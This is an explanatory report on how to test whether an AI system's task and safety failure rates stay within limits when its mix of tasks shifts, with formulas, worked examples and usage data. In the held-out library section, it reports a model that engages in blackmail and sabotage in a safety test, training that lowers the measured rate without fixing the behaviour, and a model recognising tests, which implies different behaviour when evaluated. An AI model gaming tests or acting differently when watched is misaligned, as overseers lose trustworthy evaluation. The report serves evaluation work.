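# Testing whether an AI system stays capable and safe when its mix of tasks shifts moderately

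## What it means for performance to be stable when the task mix changes

Developers usually test an AI system on a fixed set of tasks before release and report the share it fails. After release, the mix of tasks depends on what people use the system for, and it changes over time. For example, homework questions become rarer when schools close for the summer, and requests that used to be rare become more common when a company builds the system into a new product. Here, performance is stable if the system's failure rates stay within agreed limits when the task mix shifts by an amount that ordinary use produces. A stability test tries to establish this before the mix shifts.

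### When a test score predicts performance in use

An average test score is a forecast of later performance. According to Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, a score on held-out tasks, meaning tasks not used in training, is an unbiased estimate of later performance as long as the later tasks come from the same distribution. A distribution here is the range of tasks that might turn up and how likely each one is. When test tasks and deployment tasks come from different distributions, which statisticians call distribution shift, the score is no longer guaranteed to be an unbiased estimate.

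For example, in an early handwriting recognition competition run by NIST, the US standards institute, the training samples came from Census workers and the official test samples from high-school students. Systems with an error rate below 1% on held-out samples of the Census workers' writing did substantially worse on the students'. That error rate was correct, but only for the Census workers' writing. The computer scientist Yann LeCun later reshuffled the data so that both groups appeared in training and in testing, which fixed the benchmark. A developer cannot do the same for a system in use, because next year's users are not available for this year's test. Storkey and Sugiyama's *Mixture Regression for Covariate Shift* notes that the presumption of a single distribution for training and test data is "commonly violated" in practice.

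There is direct evidence that the mismatch matters for chat assistants. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, took English prompts that people had sent to OpenAI's models and grouped them by period, type of user and place. They trained small open models on one group, tested them on another, and compared each with a copy trained on prompts from the test setting. The mismatched model lost 73% of these comparisons on average, which is a measure of how often it did worse, not how much worse it did. Where the two groups differed only in time, the mismatched model lost 44% and won 37%, and most of the rest were ties. The experiment shows that training data from the right setting helps models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. It does not show how much the failure rate of a large general system changes when its tasks change,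 so a tester has to measure that on the system itself.

### Two ways for a failure rate to change

Suppose a tester sorts everything the system does into a fixed set of task categories, for example by topic, language or use of tools. Let $w_k$ be the share of category $k$ in actual use. The shares add up to 1, and the full list of them, $w$, is the deployment mixture. Let $r_k$ be the failure rate within category $k$. The overall failure rate is then

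$$R(w) = \sum_k w_k \, r_k$$

Only two things in this formula can change. If the shares move while behaviour within every category stays the same, the result is a mixture shift: the system meets more of the tasks it was always bad at, or fewer. If the rate inside a category moves, because its tasks, its surroundings or the system changed, the result is a within-category change. With primes for the later values, the total change splits into one sum for each:

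$$R' - R = \sum_k (w'_k - w_k)\, r_k \;+\; \sum_k w'_k \,(r'_k - r_k)$$

A tester can calculate the first sum from old results and new shares without running the system again, but the second sum requires new results. Separating the two is useful mainly for this reason. The split is not unique. The tester could instead multiply the changes in share by the new failure rates and the changes in rate by the old shares. Each sum would then be slightly different, because some of the change comes from shares and rates changing together.

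*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) divides a drop in performance into three parts. In one of its examples, a model that predicts from demographic data whether a person has a job was right 70% of the time in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% of the time in Maryland. Maryland may have more of the people who were already hard to predict in West Virginia, which is a mixture shift. People of the same description may be more or less likely to have a job in Maryland, which is a within-category change. The rest of the drop comes from kinds of people the model rarely or never saw in training. Reweighting the old data can help with a mixture shift, while the other two parts may require fresh data.

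The mix of tasks and the way people use an AI for a given task usually change together. In the June 2026 report of its Economic Index, a series on how people use its assistant Claude, Anthropic compared how much latitude users gave the AI in Claude Code, a programming tool, and in its chat and Cowork products. The average gap was 0.37 points on a five-point scale. About two thirds of the gap arose because users gave different amounts of latitude for the same kind of output, and one third because the mix of outputs differed, so correcting only for the mix would leave most of the gap unexplained.

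Failure rates within a category can drift even when the model stays the same. Thomas and colleagues ran two fixed GPT-5.6 models on dated material and found that they predicted citations less well for later scientific papers, but answered questions about later news articles better. Users change too. As *The Statistical Compass* (2026) puts it, once users adapt, "the model becomes part of the data-generating mechanism." Anthropic (2026) found in its March Economic Index report that people who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 3 percentage points more often than newer users on the same narrow tasks. Practice may not fully explain the difference, because Claude judged the success and people with poor results may have left before the count. The longer-standing users also brought a different mix of tasks.

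Whether a change counts as a within-category change or a mixture shift depends on how finely the tester has drawn the categories. If people ask fewer questions about stretching and more about drug doses, a tester with one health category records a within-category change, while a tester who separates the two topics records a mixture shift. *Change is Hard* (2023) makes the same point about "subpopulation shift", the usual research term for a change in subgroup proportions between training and testing. It warns that different definitions of the subgroups produce vastly different problems. Finer categories help only up to a point, because no workable set of categories can separate requests by small differences in wording, and those differences can affect safety. For *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), researchers rewrote harmful queries 25 times while keeping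 their meaning, and the probability of a harmful answer moved by several orders of magnitude.

### What counts as moderate

A moderate shift is a change in the task mix that is no larger than the changes ordinary use produces between two tests, and that occurs mostly among known kinds of task. What counts as moderate therefore depends on the product and how often it is tested. Anthropic's March report shows that between November 2025 and February 2026, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations on Claude's consumer site and personal use rose from 35% to 42%, while almost all the work tasks had appeared in earlier samples. For a developer who tests every three months, that is a typical moderate shift.

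Some changes in the task mix are regular. Personal use of Claude's chat and Cowork products rises from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, with more medical questions and requests for emotional support. Tax questions were eight times as common in mid-April as on an average day in May. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* found that, in ChatGPT conversations shared by a large US panel, questions about schoolwork fell by half over the winter break. A test built on one week in term time would miss these seasonal changes.

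Other shifts accumulate over time. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports from OpenAI's data that writing fell from 34.1% of consumer ChatGPT requests in July 2024 to 21.4% in September 2026. The data leave out business accounts and the coding agent Codex, so they probably underrepresent business and technical use, according to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026). The decline averages about half a percentage point a month, which is moderate between quarterly tests but adds up to a shift well outside the definition for anyone still relying on a test from 2024. Such shifts can also happen without new customers. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that the work-related share of messages fell from 47% to 27% in a year, mainly because existing groups of users changed their habits.

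*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) divides the cases a deployed system receives into those similar to the held-out cases, those from a distinct domain, and those that users have phrased adversarially. A moderate shift changes the proportions of cases within the first group. The other two groups need their own tests.

An attacker looks for the categories and wordings in which the system fails, so past traffic does not limit how often such requests will arrive. Ordinary users change their requests for reasons that have little to do with the system's weak points. The prompts used to test for harm also differ from ordinary requests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reports a comparison of two public collections of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries, in which the collections' prompts resembled one another more than three times as strongly as they resembled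 the queries. A clean score on such a collection is therefore not evidence about ordinary use without a further assumption linking the two. Likewise, a low failure rate in ordinary traffic is not evidence that the system can resist a determined attacker.

A test cannot show how a system will perform on wholly new uses if they fall outside the test's support, the set of tasks that have some chance of occurring. For example, data from an emergency department cannot reliably show how a model will perform in intensive care, because some events in intensive care never happen in an emergency department (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021, *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*). In the formula, a tester can raise $w_k$ from 5% to 15%, but if the test contained no tasks from category $k$, there is no $r_k$ to multiply it by. The term "subpopulation shift" can confuse readers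 of the research literature, because *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) uses it for subgroups entirely absent from training, which is almost the opposite of a change in familiar proportions. No model generalises to data that bear no resemblance to its training data (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*).

Let $W$ be the set of mixtures that a moderate shift could reach from the present one, $w_0$. For a given type of failure, the system is stable if $R(w) \le L$ for every $w$ in $W$, where the pass limit $L$ is the highest failure rate the tester will accept. The limit can also apply to the rise, $R(w) - R(w_0)$. A claim that a system is stable is incomplete without $W$ and $L$. This definition covers only mixture shift, since it holds each category's failure rate $r_k$ fixed, so within-category change needs a separate check.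 Mixture shift can change $R$ only when failure rates differ between categories. If they were all equal, $R$ would be the same for every mixture, because the shares always add up to 1.

### Task failures, safety failures and the running example

The task failure rate is the share of tasks that the system does not complete acceptably. The safety failure rate is the share of responses or runs that show a defined harmful or dishonest behaviour. A system that refused every health question would have a perfect safety record in that category but complete none of its tasks, and a single score combining the two rates would hide this difference. *SSP-Bench* (2026) tests factual accuracy, safety and excessive refusal separately, with a separate average for each.

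The following example describes a general assistant with five task categories. Its numbers are invented, and later sections use it again. "Agentic tool use" means tasks in which the system takes several steps in other software, such as a browser or a calendar. Each "adds" column gives the share times the rate to its left, in percentage points.

| Task category (invented data) | Share of use | Task failure rate | Adds | Safety failure rate | Adds |
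|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 35% | 4% | 1.40 | 0.02% | 0.007 |
| Information | 30% | 6% | 1.80 | 0.05% | 0.015 |
| Coding | 20% | 10% | 2.00 | 0.05% | 0.010 |
| Health and personal advice | 10% | 8% | 0.80 | 0.50% | 0.050 |
| Agentic tool use | 5% | 25% | 1.25 | 1.00% | 0.050 |
| **Overall** | **100%** | | **7.25%** | | **0.132%** |

The baseline rates are therefore 7.25% for task failures and 0.132% for safety failures. Coding contributes the most task failures. Health advice and agentic tool use make up 15% of the traffic but cause about three quarters of the safety failures.

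If ten percentage points of traffic now move from coding to health advice and the failure rates within each task type stay the same, the overall task failure rate falls slightly, to 7.05%, because the system completes health tasks a little more reliably than coding tasks. The overall safety failure rate rises by about a third, to 0.177%. A developer who watched only task performance would record an improvement. Nor could the developer identify the cause from the safety figure alone, because it would also reach 0.177% if the task mix stayed the same and the safety failure rate within health advice rose from 0.50% to 0.95%.

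Another reason to measure the two separately is that safety failures are much rarer. A random sample of 1,000 tasks from this mixture would contain, on average, about 72 task failures and between one and two safety failures. That is enough to estimate the task failure rate roughly, but far too few to estimate the safety failure rate. For that, the tester needs either a much larger sample of ordinary traffic, the source used in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), or extra tasks from the categories where safety failures are concentrated.

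To test stability, the tester first measures the mix of tasks the system handles in deployment and how much that mix tends to change. The tester then assembles a library of held-out tasks that covers the mix, sets sample sizes and pass limits, and runs the system on the tasks. From the results, the tester recomputes failure rates for other mixes to find the worst mix within the expected range and the smallest shift that breaks a limit. The tester evaluates unfamiliar kinds of task separately and, after release, compares the forecast with what happened.

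## Measuring the deployment mixture and how far it moves

A developer estimates the deployment mixture by drawing a random sample of traffic, sorting it into task categories and calculating each category's share. These shares are the weights $w_k$ in the overall failure rate. The developer can compare them between periods to determine how large a shift a stability test should cover.

### Sampling and classifying traffic

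Counting messages, conversations or agent runs gives different mixtures for the same traffic, so the developer first has to decide which to count. If the safety failure rate is per response, the shares should also be shares of responses. Chatterji and colleagues sampled about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations and took one message from each. Their classifier also read up to ten earlier messages, because a message like "10 more" makes no sense alone. A co-author explains in the newsletter Forklightning that whole conversations give the most context, but many people keep one ongoing conversation that jumps between topics.

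The unit of counting matters even more for agents. Claude Code splits coding work into many small calls to the model, and Anthropic labels each call as a separate task. If programmers move from the chat site to Claude Code, the number of coding calls can rise even if they write no more code than before.

A sample also has to cover the whole period it stands for. Anthropic's Economic Index used seven-day samples until its June 2026 report, which used conversations sampled every day. For its Signals data on ChatGPT, OpenAI classifies 100,000 consumer messages a month and weights them so that each day counts in proportion to its traffic. Both ChatGPT datasets exclude users who gave their age as under 18, and Chatterji and colleagues also left out deleted conversations and banned accounts. The excluded traffic may contain a different mix of sensitive requests, so a developer preparing a safety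 test should sample as much of the traffic as its privacy rules allow. Outside researchers can use public collections of conversations, but these skew toward casual use, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026).

A language model usually assigns each item to one category from a fixed list, which for ChatGPT has 24 categories grouped into seven broader topics. People then label a sample by hand to check the model's choices. Chatterji and colleagues used 149 public conversations for this check, about six per category, which is too few to estimate an error rate for each category. The human annotators agreed only moderately with one another on the topic, with a kappa of 0.46, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

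Classifier errors distort both the measured share of each task and the measured change in that share. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of health requests and wrongly labels 2% of everything else as health. A true health share of 10% then appears as 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 10.8%, and a true share of 20% appears as 19.6%, so a rise of 10 points is measured as 8.8. A developer who knows both error rates can recover the true share by subtracting 0.02 from the measured share and dividing by 0.88. A new classifier with different error rates can show movement where there was none, so a developer who changes classifiers should also run the new one on an old sample.

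The 95% margin of error for a share $w_k$ estimated from $n$ independent items is roughly $1.96\sqrt{w_k(1-w_k)/n}$. A category with 5% of traffic has a margin of about 1 percentage point with 2,000 messages and 0.14 points with 100,000. Messages from the same person tend to be similar, so the real margin is wider. Resampling whole users instead of single messages accounts for this.

These margins leave out differences in method. Chatterji and colleagues put writing at 36% of ChatGPT messages in July 2024, while OpenAI's later monthly series gives 34.1% for the same month. The two series differ in sampling and averaging, and OpenAI adds random noise to the later one to protect privacy. Anyone who compared the first month of one series with the last month of the other could mistake a difference in method of about two percentage points for a shift in usage.

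### Three measures of distance

Let $w$ be the old mixture and $w'$ the new one. Three common measures of the distance between them are

$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac12 \sum_k |w'_k - w_k|, \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \sum_k w'_k \ln\frac{w'_k}{w_k}, \qquad \rho = \max_k \frac{w'_k}{w_k}$$

Total variation distance (TV) is the share of traffic that has moved. Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) is the average logarithm of the ratio of new to old share, weighted by the new shares. The last measure, $\rho$, is the largest of those ratios.

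In the running example, coding fell from 20% to 10% and health advice rose from 10% to 20%. The total variation distance is half of 0.10 + 0.10, which is 0.10. The divergence is 0.10 ln(0.5) + 0.20 ln(2) = 0.069, and the largest ratio is 2. The table compares this shift with two others that also move ten percentage points.

| Ten points of traffic move (invented data) | TV | KL | Largest ratio | Safety failure rate after the shift |
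|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing to information | 0.10 | 0.031 | 1.33 | 0.135% |
| Coding to health advice | 0.10 | 0.069 | 2.00 | 0.177% |
| Coding to agentic tool use | 0.10 | 0.095 | 3.00 | 0.227% |

Total variation distance is the easiest of the three measures to explain. It also directly limits how much the overall failure rate can change if the rates within categories stay fixed. The change is at most the distance times the gap between the highest and lowest category rates. But the distance counts a percentage point of traffic the same whichever category it moves to. The other two measures are more sensitive to growth in small categories, where the example's safety failures are concentrated.

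The largest ratio also limits how much rare failures can increase. If no category has more than doubled its share, the overall failure rate cannot have more than doubled either. This ratio can be large even when the total variation distance is small, as with the eightfold rise in tax questions at the April filing deadline. If tax questions normally made up 0.5% of conversations (an invented figure), they would have reached 4%, giving a largest ratio of 8 but a total variation distance of only 3.5 percentage points.

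Kullback-Leibler divergence is harder to interpret, and it depends on the direction of comparison. For the move from coding to agentic tool use, it is 0.095 with the new shares as weights and 0.084 with the old and new mixtures swapped. Both it and the largest ratio become infinite if the new mixture contains a category that the old one lacked, which is a useful warning because old results cannot cover that category. Total variation distance gives no such warning, because a new category with 1% of traffic adds only one point. A sensible default is to report the size of a shift as a total variation distance, with the largest ratio beside it.

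### How fine the categories should be

Coarse categories hide movement because increases and decreases inside a category cancel out. If half of the health questions change from stretching to drug doses while health advice keeps its 10% share, the distance computed on the five categories is zero, although 5% of all traffic has moved. In general, if $p(t)$ and $p'(t)$ are the old and new probabilities of a single task $t$, then for any category $E$

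$$\Big|\sum_{t \in E} \big(p'(t) - p(t)\big)\Big| \;\le\; \sum_{t \in E} |p'(t) - p(t)|$$

The left side is the change in the category's share, and the right side is the movement of the tasks inside it. Summing the inequality over all categories shows that the distance between true category shares is never larger than the distance between the full task distributions. The same is true of the other two measures.

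Sampling noise, by contrast, inflates the measured distance. Two samples from an unchanged mixture still differ by chance, and every difference adds to the distance. With 2,000 messages in each sample, the average distance from noise alone would be about 2 points for the running example's five categories and about 25 points for 400 equally common categories. A developer who splits categories too finely will therefore always measure a large shift, even when the mixture hasn't changed.

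Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, give an error bound that takes the number of categories into account. They study agents that rewrite their own prompts, code and tools, and they need to know how far the tasks used for evaluation differ from those in deployment. The same calculation works for two periods of traffic. The developer fixes $m$ categories in advance, draws $n_1$ independent tasks from one source and $n_2$ from the other, and computes the shares $\hat p_i$ and $\hat q_i$ in each sample. The estimator is

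$$\widehat{\mathrm{TV}} = \frac12 \sum_{i=1}^{m} |\hat p_i - \hat q_i|$$

With probability at least $1-\beta$, it differs from the true distance between the category shares by at most

$$\varepsilon = \frac12 \sum_{j=1}^{2} \left( \sqrt{\frac{m}{n_j}} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\beta)}{n_j}} \right)$$

The first square root bounds the average error, which grows with the number of categories, and the second allows for an unlucky sample. With five categories and 10,000 tasks per sample, the error is at most 5 points at 95% confidence. With 100,000 tasks per sample, the bound is 1.6 points for five categories, 2.4 for 24 and 7.2 for 400. The bound is conservative because it holds for any mixture, and resampling the data will often give a narrower range.

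Even when the category distance is known precisely, using it to limit the change in performance requires an assumption about scores within each category. Cai and colleagues prove that if each system's expected score, between 0 and 1, is the same on every task within a category, then that system's average score cannot differ between the two sources by more than the category distance. If expected scores within a category differ by up to $\zeta$, the limit becomes the distance plus $\zeta$. In practice the developer also adds the sampling error $\varepsilon$, which makes the limit $\widehat{\mathrm{TV}} + \varepsilon + \zeta$.

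This condition is demanding because it covers every task in a category, not just the typical ones. If a system never fails on stretching questions but fails on 40% of questions about drug doses, a health category that contains both has a $\zeta$ of at least 0.4, and the limit is useless. A developer can find violations by looking for subgroups with different failure rates, but cannot prove that none remain. The condition suggests grouping tasks that the system handles about equally well, even if this splits a topic by risk, length or use of tools. It is also safer to classify finely and merge small categories later, as OpenAI does with its 24 categories, because a developer who stores only coarse labels has to classify the traffic again to split them.

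### How far real mixtures have moved

Published usage data rarely include the share of every category, but they can still give a lower bound on how far the mixture has moved. Because shares add up to 1, the increases and the decreases have the same total, which is the total variation distance between the old and new mixtures. If only some shares are known, the distance is at least the larger of the total known increase and the total known decrease.

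Chatterji and colleagues found that writing fell from 36% of ChatGPT messages in July 2024 to 24% a year later, while technical help fell from 12% to around 5%. Together, these declines imply a distance of at least about 19 points. The gains also total about 19 points, with information-seeking rising from 14% to 24%, multimedia gaining about 5 points, and the small remaining topics together gaining about 4. Practical guidance stayed at roughly 29%.

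Other ways of dividing the same traffic give different distances. The split between work-related and other messages moved by 20 points between June 2024 and June 2025. Chatterji and colleagues also sorted messages by whether the user was asking for information, asking the system to do something ("doing"), or expressing a view or feeling. The mix of these three types moved by only about 11 points, mostly because "doing" fell from about 46% to 35%. These results are consistent because each is a lower bound on how far the mix of individual tasks moved.

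The task mix on Claude's consumer site shifted faster per month, though the comparison covers a much shorter period. Between November 2025 and February 2026, coursework fell by 7 points and personal use rose by 7. Work, the remaining share, fell from 46% to 45%, according to The Decoder. The distance is therefore between 7 and 8 points, given rounding.

| System and period | Categories compared | Distance in percentage points |
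|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, June 2024 to June 2025 | Work, other | 20 |
| ChatGPT, July 2024 to July 2025 | Topics, some shares missing | At least 19 |
| ChatGPT, July 2024 to June 2025 | Asking, doing, expressing | About 11 |
| ChatGPT, July 2024 to September 2026 | Writing, other | 12.7 |
| Claude.ai, November 2025 to February 2026 | Work, personal, coursework | 7 to 8 |
| Claude chat and Cowork, weekday to weekend | Personal, other | Just under 15 |

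The long ChatGPT comparison, from 2024 to 2026, uses OpenAI's later series. Writing's share fell over those 26 months by only slightly more than the 12 points that Chatterji and colleagues measured in the first year, which suggests that its decline has slowed. The mixture as a whole may not have settled, because the shares of other topics could have kept changing.

Claude's mixture changes more between a weekday and a weekend than it did between the two samples taken three months apart. It also varies within the day. Anthropic found that recipe requests were 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average, while requests for sleep advice peaked around 5 a.m. A developer who compared a Tuesday in one quarter with a Saturday in the next would mostly be measuring the difference between weekdays and weekends.

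Seasonal changes are harder to separate from a longer trend with only two samples, but comparing countries can help. PPC Land, using Anthropic's data, reports that coursework fell by 12 points in countries where students were on break and by 5 points where schools were in term. School holidays therefore probably explain much of the fall, though not all of it. Claude was also gaining casual users at the time, partly through a Super Bowl advertising campaign.

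Product changes can move the mixture quickly. ChatGPT's multimedia share spiked in April 2025 after OpenAI released new image-generation features, then settled above its old level. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the share rose to 7.8% after another image release in April 2026 and exceeded 10% in Brazil and Colombia. A new product can also draw tasks away from an old one. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) notes that the coding agent Codex is probably taking technical work out of ChatGPT. ChatGPT would then have fewer coding tasks even if its users code as much as before.

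Some drift comes from users themselves. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people had tried twice as many kinds of task six months after signing up as in their first four weeks. More than half of active users now mainly use a language other than English. Classifying usage by topic would miss a change in language, so a developer whose system performs worse in some languages needs to classify by language too.

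### Choosing the shift size to test

The developer first decides over what period the pass limit has to hold. If it applies to the monthly average, weekday and weekend traffic largely balance out, and the developer should compare monthly mixtures. If it has to hold every day, the test must also cover the shift between weekdays and weekends, which for Claude would be at least 15 points.

To measure past movement, a developer who tests every three months should compare mixtures three months apart, using the same categories and classifier throughout. Two years of monthly data provide 21 such pairs, but the pairs overlap, so they contain much less independent evidence than 21 separate quarters would. The largest distance among them is a reasonable starting point. The average would be too small, since actual shifts would often exceed it. For ChatGPT, a distance of 20 points over a year implies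 that the quarterly distances averaged at least 5 points, because the distance over the year cannot exceed the sum of the four quarterly distances.

If that history covers at least a full year, it already includes seasonal swings, and adding them again would count them twice. With a shorter history, the developer can estimate the missing seasons from another product or from countries with different school calendars. Keeping each seasonal mixture as a separate test case also helps, because the task shares from last year's exam period or tax deadline are more realistic than an arbitrary mixture at the same distance.

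Planned product changes need their own estimate because past traffic does not include them. Cai and colleagues analyse what happens when an updated agent changes the tasks that users bring to it. They show that the total drift is at most the change caused by the update plus the change in outside conditions. They also point out that a developer cannot use samples collected after the update to set a limit on drift before it. A trial with a small group of users can provide an early estimate, although volunteers may use a new feature more than other people will. Where no trial is possible, the developer can look at how far earlier launches moved the mixture.

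Suppose the developer in the running example tests every three months and has never seen the mixture move by more than 7 points over any three-month period, holidays included. The next release adds a calendar tool, and a trial suggests that agentic tool use will rise from 5% to 8% of traffic. The developer adds these 3 points to the 7 and tests for shifts of up to 10 points, or a total variation distance of 0.10. That is somewhat more than Claude.ai's mixture moved in three months but half of what ChatGPT's work share moved in a year, so a developer who tested once a year would need a larger figure.

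The ten points limit the size of the shift but not its direction. The developer should test a mixture that reflects the expected growth in agentic tool use, and a search for the worst-case mixture covers directions the developer did not expect.

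## Building a library of held-out tasks

The tester needs a failure rate for every category to turn the measured shares into a forecast. These rates come from a held-out task library, a set of labelled tasks that the developer keeps out of training, tuning and threshold-setting. Every test draws from this library, so a leak or a gap in it affects all the later calculations.

### What "held out" has to exclude

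A task is held out if it has had no influence on the system. The developer must keep it out of the training data and must also avoid using it to tune prompts or safeguards, choose thresholds, or repeatedly check whether the latest version is better.

Any of these leaks can make the system look better than it is, and a leak in a weak category also makes it look more stable. Suppose the library's agentic tasks in the running example leak into safety training. The safety failure rate measured on them drops from 1.00% to 0.20%, while the rate on other agentic tasks stays at 1.00%. If ten percentage points of traffic then move from coding to agentic tool use, the true overall rate rises from 0.132% to 0.227%, but the estimate from the library rises only from 0.092% to 0.107%. The leak hides less than a third of the initial failure rate but more than four fifths of the increase. Leaks are probably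 most common in weak categories, because developers usually work hardest on those.

Leaks of benchmark questions into training data are widespread. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) prompted four public base models (models not yet trained to act as assistants) with a few solved examples from each of 20 benchmarks. Some models continued past their own answer and wrote out other test questions word for word, with the official solutions. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Marking every reproduced item as wrong lowered that model's average score from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first of the four models to last. That correction is harsh, because the model could presumably have solved some of the items anyway. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) gives a cleaner estimate from a controlled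 experiment. Adding three copies of six benchmarks to a small model's fine-tuning data raised its scores on them by an average of 10.8 points, compared with fine-tuning on a similar amount of clean data.

Training on close copies of the test tasks can make results misleading in the same way. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4 on generated dilemmas similar in structure to those in their safety test, which measures behaviour such as blackmail and sabotage. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour fell from 22% to about 3%, but this kind of training did not reduce misalignment in separate audits that used other situations. Developers can also cause this problem by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT, or chain of thought, is a model's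 written reasoning) warns that there are many ways to put training pressure on behaviour that developers intended to hold out.

Tuning prompts on library tasks has a smaller effect. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared candidate prompts for eleven open models on maths and law questions. Picking the best prompt and reporting its score on the same questions overstated accuracy by 1 to 3 points on average, and by 5 in the worst setting. Part of that gap arises because their reference score averages over several good prompts instead of using only the best one.

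Tuning a threshold on the library is especially likely to distort safety results because the library contains so few safety failures. Suppose it contains five, and a safeguard blocks any response whose risk score exceeds a threshold. The developer can lower the threshold until the safeguard blocks all five. The measured safety failure rate is then zero, even if the safeguard still misses most such failures in use.

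Repeated checking is the hardest leak to avoid, and researchers disagree about how much harm it does. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on five small image and language tasks and chose their settings either on the test set or on separate data. Choosing on the test set inflated scores, but often by less than other sources of chance variation, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. This is more reassuring for a leaderboard, which ranks models, than for a stability test, which compares a failure rate with a fixed limit.

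The danger also grows with the number of results that developers see from each run. Five categories, each with a task score and a safety score, give ten results. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, consider $k$ systems, each designed using earlier results. In the worst case, the size of the test set needed to identify the best score reliably grows only with $\log k$ if the number of criteria is fixed, but with $\sqrt{k}$ once the number of criteria grows like $\log k$. They also attacked four public benchmarks by submitting thousands of random combinations of two models. With feedback on individual tasks, the attacker's final system came first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in 95% of trials, compared with 49% when feedback was limited to new records in the overall score. The attack needed up to 32,768 submissions, and they do not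 establish how often the problem occurs in ordinary development.

A developer can limit the damage by giving the people who tune the system less information. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proposes telling them only whether a new version passed, and using a test that allows in advance for every possible sequence of earlier answers. Ten pass-or-fail answers can form at most 1,024 sequences. Dividing a 5% chance of error equally among them makes the margin of error about 2.4 times as wide, which the tester can plan for. The tester still needs results by category to compute scores for other task mixtures, but can keep them from the development team, which can use a separate set of tasks to find and fix faults.

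In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) argue that keeping a test set private prevents only one of five kinds of leak, in which the task itself enters the training data. The training data may also include the document an expert used to write the task, such as a published medical case report, or the outcome of an event that the task asks the model to predict. The task may follow such a common pattern that the model can answer without the intended reasoning. Or an agent may find the answer during the test, for example in a project's version history or on the web. This last leak can occur in some runs and not others, so the tester has to isolate the system and review its actions every time.

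However, familiarity with library tasks distorts the forecast only when it gives the system an advantage that it will not have on later tasks. If users also ask about published medical cases, for example, the system's knowledge of those cases is not a leak, because it will help as much in deployment as in the test.

### Where the tasks come from

No single source of tasks is good enough on its own.

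| Source | Realism | Privacy | Rare harms | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent production traffic | Highest for current uses | Needs permission and removal of personal details | Very few in a random sample | Hard, since few requests have a reference answer |
| Public conversations | Real requests, but from other users or products | Personal details may remain | Few, with uneven coverage | Hard, and existing labels may not fit |
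| Expert-written tasks | Often recognisable as tests | Few problems | Good for harms that experts foresee | Easier, since the expert can write the scoring rule |
| Generated tasks | Varies with the generator | Few problems, unless based on real conversations | Cheap to produce in quantity | Easy only if the generator fixes a correct answer |

Production traffic is the best starting point for common tasks, but privacy rules and technical limits exclude parts of it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models. It removed identifying information and excluded temporary chats, business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files. A library built this way would contain no tasks about attached documents, however common they are in production. Conversations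 from these users may also enter later training data, so the developer has to set aside the library's share before anyone assembles that data.

Outside testers can use public collections such as WildChat, on which OpenAI measured failure rates that were mostly within a factor of about eleven of those in production. However, public conversations may already be in a model's training data, and their labels can mean something different from what a tester needs. For example, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, used a language model to check a public safety dataset in which "chosen" means only that an answer was the safer of two. The model classified 82% of the chosen answers as unsafe.

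For rare harms, the tester usually has to add tasks that experts write or a model generates. The main weakness is that a system may recognise these tasks as tests and behave differently. According to The Daily Pac's *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026), GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real traffic as a test, but nearly 100% of the tasks in traditional evaluations. It may help to start from a real request and change only the detail that makes it risky, although, as Anthropic notes about its own audits, simulated deployments are never perfect replicas of real ones. Generated library tasks should also come from different templates than any generated training data. Otherwise they become close copies of that data, like those that misled Kutasov and colleagues.

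### Designing the library step by step

The developer first lists the task attributes that are likely to change once the system is in use and might affect failure rates. Topic, language, length, number of turns, tool use and stakes cover most cases. Stakes means how much harm a bad response could do, so a question about drug doses has higher stakes than one about stretching.

Each task then gets a label for every attribute, even those the current categories don't use. These labels can reveal gaps even in a large library. For example, annotators of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems, estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to fix each one. The research group Epoch AI points out that around 90% of the fixes would take under an hour, and only three would take more than four hours. The benchmark therefore provides almost no evidence about how a system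 would perform if users started giving it day-long tasks.

The developer next decides how many tasks each category needs. They cannot fill every combination of labels, since 24 topics, five languages, three lengths, three ranges of turns, two tool settings and three levels of stakes would make 6,480 combinations. A more practical approach is to set a minimum number of tasks for each category, each important label, and a few combinations where failures seem likely, such as high-stakes agentic tasks.

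Suppose the library in the running example has 2,000 tasks. If they were sampled in proportion to traffic, only 100 would be agentic, so the developer sets a minimum of 300 tasks per category.

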